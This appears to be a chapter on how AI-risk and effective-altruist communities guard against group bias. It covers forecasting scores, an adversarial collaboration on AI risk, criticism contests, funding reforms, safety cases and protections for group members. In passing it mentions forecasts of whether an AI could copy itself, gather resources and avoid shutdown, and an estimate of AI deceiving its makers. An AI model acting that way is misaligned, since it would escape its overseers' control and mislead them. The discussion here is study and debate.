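People who never find out whether they were right can stay overconfident for decades. Scored forecasts give them some results to learn from. A forecaster writes down the probability that an event will happen by a set date. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens by then and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and one of 60% scores 0.36.

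Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely, and says so, can expect a score of

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If the same forecaster says 90% to sound decisive, the expected score gets worse:

0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

An American intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament on world politics from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers who received probability training, which took less than an hour, were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained volunteers. However, most of the questions had answers within about a year. In the persuasion tournament on existential risk, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to people's views on extinction. We therefore can't use good short-term scores to decide whose long-term estimates to trust, but we can still use bad ones to identify habitually overconfident people before deferring to them.

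Bets make overconfidence cost money, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Doubling the money over thirteen years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone with a large credit card debt could have reason to borrow at that rate whatever they thought of AI.

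People could bet on earlier signs of danger instead. But Simon refused Ehrlich's second bet because the two could not agree on what counted as a sign.

### Looking for signs that would change minds

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which 22 people who disagreed looked together for evidence that would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. All the worried participants were experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median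 worried participant spent 31.

At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

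The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived under permanent AI control would not count. One reader who broadly agreed with the worried group thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

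Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for questions, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Most sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments that AI might do such things, but a demonstration would have worried them. The other group would have been less worried after years of progress without one. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

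Such signs are hard to find partly because, mathematically, a sign can be expected to bring two people's estimates closer only if they disagree about how likely it is to appear. Suppose a worried person at 20% and a sceptic at 0.1% both think a sign has a 50% chance of appearing. Suppose also that they would move to 30% and 0.2% if it appeared, and to 10% and zero if it didn't. The gap would then be either 29.8 or 10 points, which averages 19.9, the same as before. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, which left few signs that could be expected to bring them closer.

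The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought that AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave a 30% chance. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

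Several sceptics also thought their own estimates were alarmingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". People who disagree about the probability may therefore agree about what to do, so their failure to converge may matter less for policy than it first appears.

The adversarial collaboration took roughly 1,200 hours of the participants' time. Scholars in other fields report mixed results from the same method. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Scholars who agree to work with an opponent are probably more open-minded than those who refuse, so these figures may overstate how often other people would change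 their beliefs.

### Considering the opposite

An easier safeguard, which doesn't require an opponent, is for people to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this with supporters and opponents of the death penalty. They gave them two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People tended to find the study that favoured their own side more convincing, and telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to help. Another group, told to ask themselves the question at each step, was much less biased.

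The AI safety researcher checked a reassuring paper line by line and skimmed an alarming one. She might have noticed this double standard if she had asked whether the reassuring paper's use of small models would have bothered her in a study that found danger. Asking takes only a few minutes, but she has to remember to do it when she feels most sure of being fair.

Considering the opposite can also backfire. In a 2002 study by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, people who tried to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there were few alternatives. The method can also make people ignore good reasons for doubt. For example, a doctor who thinks a drug is almost certainly useless has good reason to suspect a trial that favours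 it, but she might ignore that reason if she considers the opposite.

### Dissenters and devil's advocates

Groups can appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the majority whether or not they believe what they are saying. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared this with sincere dissent. Groups that heard a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions to a problem than groups that knew the dissenter was playing a role, even when they knew the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. They may have felt they had heard the other side and could stop worrying about it.

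A devil's advocate can still be better than no critic at all. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. These experiments involved short tasks, so they don't show what happens when the same person plays the critic for years.

If it matters that dissent is sincere, a movement has to keep members who really disagree, because it can't create them by assigning people to argue the other side. This is harder, since meetings take longer and the dissenters have to put up with being in the minority. As evaporative cooling suggests, they may be the first to leave. A foundation could pay a few sceptics on long contracts that its programme staff can't cancel, which would at least remove their financial reason to agree.

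### Giving two answers

Deference can make one person's opinion look like several people's. Suppose a founder puts a risk at 60%, and three colleagues would each put it at 10% if they judged for themselves. Out of respect for the founder, each colleague moves halfway and says 35%. The four announced estimates average 41%, but the four people's own views average 23%. The founder's opinion has 63% of the weight in the first average and 25% in the second.

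The remedy is for each colleague to give two numbers, 10% as their own view and 35% as the estimate they would act on after taking the founder's view into account. Effective altruists call the first an "independent impression" and the second an "all-things-considered" belief. An outsider can then average the independent impressions without counting the founder's view several times, and the colleagues can still defer to the founder when they make a decision.

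This method would break the information cascade in which Carla said "dangerous" although her own evidence suggested that the technology was safe, because Dev would have learned what she saw. The argument for the method is strong in theory, but no experiment seems to have tested it within these movements. It takes almost no time, though some people will be embarrassed to admit how much they rely on someone else. People's "own" views may also not be very independent if the founder wrote most of what they have read.

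In the 22-person study, one of the most informative signs for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared. That inference is reasonable if the peers judge for themselves, but if everyone is waiting for everyone else to change their minds first, the evidence might never have any effect.

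### Prizes for criticism

Critics often work unpaid and risk offending people who might employ them. Prizes pay at least some of them and signal that criticism is welcome. Four contests in 2022 and 2023 offered substantial sums.

| Contest | Prize money | Entries | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism criticism contest, 2022 | $120,000 | 341 | None announced with the results |
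| Future Fund, 2022 | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize | Unknown | None; the fund collapsed |
| GiveWell, 2022 | About $120,000 | 49 | Revised estimates, with some money likely to move between programmes |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $225,000 | 135 | None announced; judges' views moved little |

Alex Bates won the first contest's largest award, $25,000, for two essays on GiveWell's calculations and how to handle the uncertainty in them. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of a well-known forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and Lukas Gloor won the same amount for an essay on population ethics. The judges admired Bates's work but were not sure it should change which charities GiveWell recommends.

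By one reader's count, only four of the contest's 31 winning entries criticised effective altruism itself, while the others mostly dealt with particular organisations, calculations or ideas. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* praised the organisers for paying for public criticism but objected to how they had framed the contest. To the judges' credit, it won $1,000, but Sven Rone's warning about relying on Sam Bankman-Fried won nothing. The judges could not have known which warnings among the 341 entries would come true, but this one concerned a donor on whom much of the movement depended.

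Bankman-Fried's foundation ran the most ambitious contest. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead published his probabilities and how far an essay would have to move them to win. For example, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if people developed AGI by 2070. Anyone who persuaded the fund to lower that to 7% or raise it to 35% would win $500,000, and larger changes would win more. Because the fund was judging challenges to its own beliefs, a panel of superforecasters would also review some entries and could award prizes that the fund had wrongly withheld.

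Naming the numbers in advance made it harder to praise a criticism and then ignore it. But readers pointed out that the contest offered no prize for showing that the fund was right about the danger but funding the wrong work. Another reader said that it was hard to change the fund's mind without knowing why it held its views, and feared that the fund would treat an unclaimed prize as proof that it was right. The contest was never completed, because FTX went bankrupt before the deadline and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone connected with the fund had foreseen the existential risk to the fund itself.

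Open Philanthropy revived the idea with smaller prizes for essays on how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely it was to lead to catastrophe. Schukraft named six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One of the two $50,000 prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another winner estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default deceive its makers about its goals.

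Most of the winning essays in Open Philanthropy's contest on AI risk argued for less concern, and one reader was upset that the foundation seemed to be losing interest in the danger just as it became urgent. An organiser had already told someone else that the judges wanted the best challenges to their own views and that the essays had not changed those views very much. The reader wanted the announcement itself to say so. The foundation's grants for AI safety have since risen sharply, but this does not mean that the judges were closed-minded, since AI has also advanced quickly since 2023. Awarding a prize shows that the judges liked an argument, but not that it changed their views.

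Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the persuasion tournament, and called the results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future work. Few funders give so much to people who might prove them wrong, but the institute now depends partly on funding from the organisation whose views it is challenging.

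GiveWell's contest had the clearest results. One winning essay led GiveWell to expect a 5% to 10% change in its estimate for a programme of chlorine dispensers, which make water safe to drink. Michael Plant and two colleagues at the Happier Lives Institute received $20,000 for an earlier criticism of its estimates for deworming. GiveWell expected to lower those estimates by 10% to 30%, and thought the correction would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of its funding. It did not expect the contest to change which charities were on its list.

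GiveWell publishes its calculations step by step, so a critic can point to a particular number and show how much a mistake matters, but measurement can do more than criticism. Evidence Action's *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard* describes how surveys found that fewer people were using its chlorine dispensers than expected, and the charity decided to withdraw them from parts of Uganda. No similar survey can show whether a grant is preventing extinction.

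### The reforms in "Doing EA Better"

About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, wrote the anonymous critique *Doing EA Better*. They argued that the movement tries to make individuals less biased but neglects group structure, which matters more. The study of competitive debaters gives this argument some support, since experienced debaters knew about the bias and still had it.

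They wanted a wider range of people to control funding, and they wanted stricter disclosure of conflicts of interest and protection for whistle-blowers. They also proposed choosing some grants by lottery after rejecting the worst applications. In small experiments, randomly chosen members or rotating panels would distribute money with advice from experts. The movement would then shift towards collective funding decisions within five years.

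More funders would make critics safer, because few critics would offend all of them. But the same independence makes it easier to fund something harmful. If each of five independent funders has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It matters most for work that could do great harm, such as research on deadly viruses, and hardly at all for an essay about a foundation's mistakes. Funders could therefore consult each other about dangerous projects and decide on their own whether to fund criticism.

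Some evidence supports awarding grants by lottery. In a 2018 experiment, 43 scientists reviewed applications that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded, and different reviewers of the same application hardly agreed on its quality. If experts cannot reliably rank good proposals, choosing among those proposals by lottery sacrifices little quality and prevents reviewers from favouring their friends. A lottery would sacrifice much more in a field where a few projects are far better than the rest and experts can recognise them.

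Democratic control faces a more basic obstacle, because most of the money belongs to a few donors, who can stop giving if they dislike the decisions. Effective altruism also has no official membership, so a vote would need a rule about who could take part, and a determined group could sign up its supporters. Donors could avoid both problems by giving a randomly selected panel a small part of their budget and comparing its choices with their own. But for existential risk, they would have no results to show whose choices were better.

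The critique also relied on research suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better, but the evidence depends on the kind of diversity. In a 2007 review of earlier studies, Sujin and Irwin Horwitz found that teams with more varied skills and expertise did somewhat better, while variety in age, sex and ethnicity had no clear effect. A movement that wants to make fewer mistakes should therefore start by recruiting people with different skills and expertise, though there may be other good reasons to recruit from a wider range of backgrounds.

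### A code for safety research

Some proposals concentrate on the research itself. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a code of eight principles. Researchers would publish their plans in advance, release their data and code, report failures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a list of what they don't know. An independent team would try to disprove any major claim that a method makes AI safer. Speculative early work would have to meet only a few of these requirements, while research that companies use to justify releasing a system would have to meet nearly all of them.

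The code would also require researchers to get approval from a committee that includes outsiders before withholding something dangerous. The committee's members would sign a public record that something is secret and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Donors still would not know whether research like MIRI's was going well, but they would know that somebody outside the organisation had agreed it needed to be private.

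Navaie examined ten papers to see how far researchers already follow such rules. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second person scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the scores, so different readers can apply the code in much the same way. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every area of research, but its average in the paper's own table is about 0.6. The two principles that scored zero in every area were full reporting and keeping track of uncertainty.

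Nobody has tested whether following the code makes research more reliable, and Navaie calls it a proposal rather than a "validated intervention". It would also be expensive. A company that adopted it alone would spend time on checks while its competitors moved ahead, so Navaie wants journals, funders and regulators to require it of everyone. Funders might set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute important claims. Researchers could still follow the rules in form only, which is why the code includes random inspections.

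Even a perfect code would miss much of how people in these movements form their beliefs, because it applies to research papers, and many people decide how worried to be by reading essays and talking to friends.

### Letting each side be biased

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, accept that people will argue for what they want to be true, and try to make use of that tendency. They expect a company's own team to make the strongest *safety case* it can, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They say other people should then try just as hard to find its flaws, as opposing lawyers do in court.

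The team first looks for flaws in its own argument, perhaps by imagining that the system has caused a disaster and asking what most likely went wrong. Colleagues who did not work on the argument then review it, and then outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers do the same. The team revises the argument after each round and records any doubts it can't resolve.

The evidence for outside review is thin. Barrett and colleagues cite one such review, which found that a missile defence system might launch by accident. Someone involved thought the reviewers noticed the problem partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe. This success is encouraging, but one case does not show how often reviewers miss such problems.

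Barrett and colleagues expect the opposing biases to cancel out, or at least correct each other, which requires two sides of roughly equal strength. In court, both lawyers can examine the evidence, and the judge should have no stake in the verdict. At an AI company, the staff know the system far better than outside reviewers do, and the executives who make the final decision hope to sell it. The competitive debaters remained biased after hearing their opponents for an hour, so the decision should go to someone who has not argued for either side. If Nemeth's results apply here, the reviewers should also include people who sincerely doubt that the system is safe.

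The method has also shown how much confidence a safety case requires. Barrett and colleagues examined part of an argument that an AI could not help criminals to carry out cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to be right. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each. With fifty such components, the same confidence in each would give only

0.993⁵⁰ ≈ 70%.

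Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe deserve the same treatment. Open Philanthropy came close to this when it asked for outside reviews of Carlsmith's report.

### Protecting members

Someone who would lose everything by leaving a group will find it hard to tell the group it is wrong. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from troubled groups, told Brennan that members of the same organisation could have very good or very bad experiences. She thought one of the main differences was whether they felt secure enough to object or leave.

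Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate. Leverage's researchers combined all three, partly because living together seemed a sensible way to save money. Brennan also recommends having several friends outside the rationalist community. If everyone in a group believes something surprising, a member should check the argument or ask an outsider they did not meet through anyone in the group. This would have defeated Brent Dill's trick of sending the one follower who agreed with him to talk to an objector.

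Members can also treat long, tense conversations about the group's own relationships as a warning, and look for work with an external measure of success. Long, abstract arguments deserve suspicion, particularly if they conclude that hurting someone is acceptable or that nothing else matters. Brennan suggests that the community discuss acts, such as murder, that people should refuse to commit however good the argument for them seems.

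This advice comes from interviews about a handful of groups, and nobody has tested whether it prevents harm. Most of it would be sensible even if Brennan were wrong about the causes. It also has drawbacks. Living apart from colleagues is expensive in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a transgender person whose family has rejected them may have found their only accepting friends in the group.

Money is often the hardest part of leaving. If rent and food cost $3,000 a month, someone who takes three months to find a new job and home needs $9,000, which would take almost four years to save at $200 a month. An employer could provide the same protection immediately by promising three months' pay to anyone who leaves, for any reason. Some people who would otherwise have stayed might take the money and leave, but an organisation that wants honest criticism from its staff should probably accept that.

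People who think that AI will soon decide humanity's fate, and that only AI safety work matters, may join any project that will have them. To reduce that pressure, Brennan wants the wider community to be honest about how few of them will get jobs in the field, and to stop treating other lives as pointless. If someone joins a worrying group, Brennan advises friends to stay in touch and talk about ordinary things, without making the person defend the group, so that the person still has someone to call if they decide to leave.
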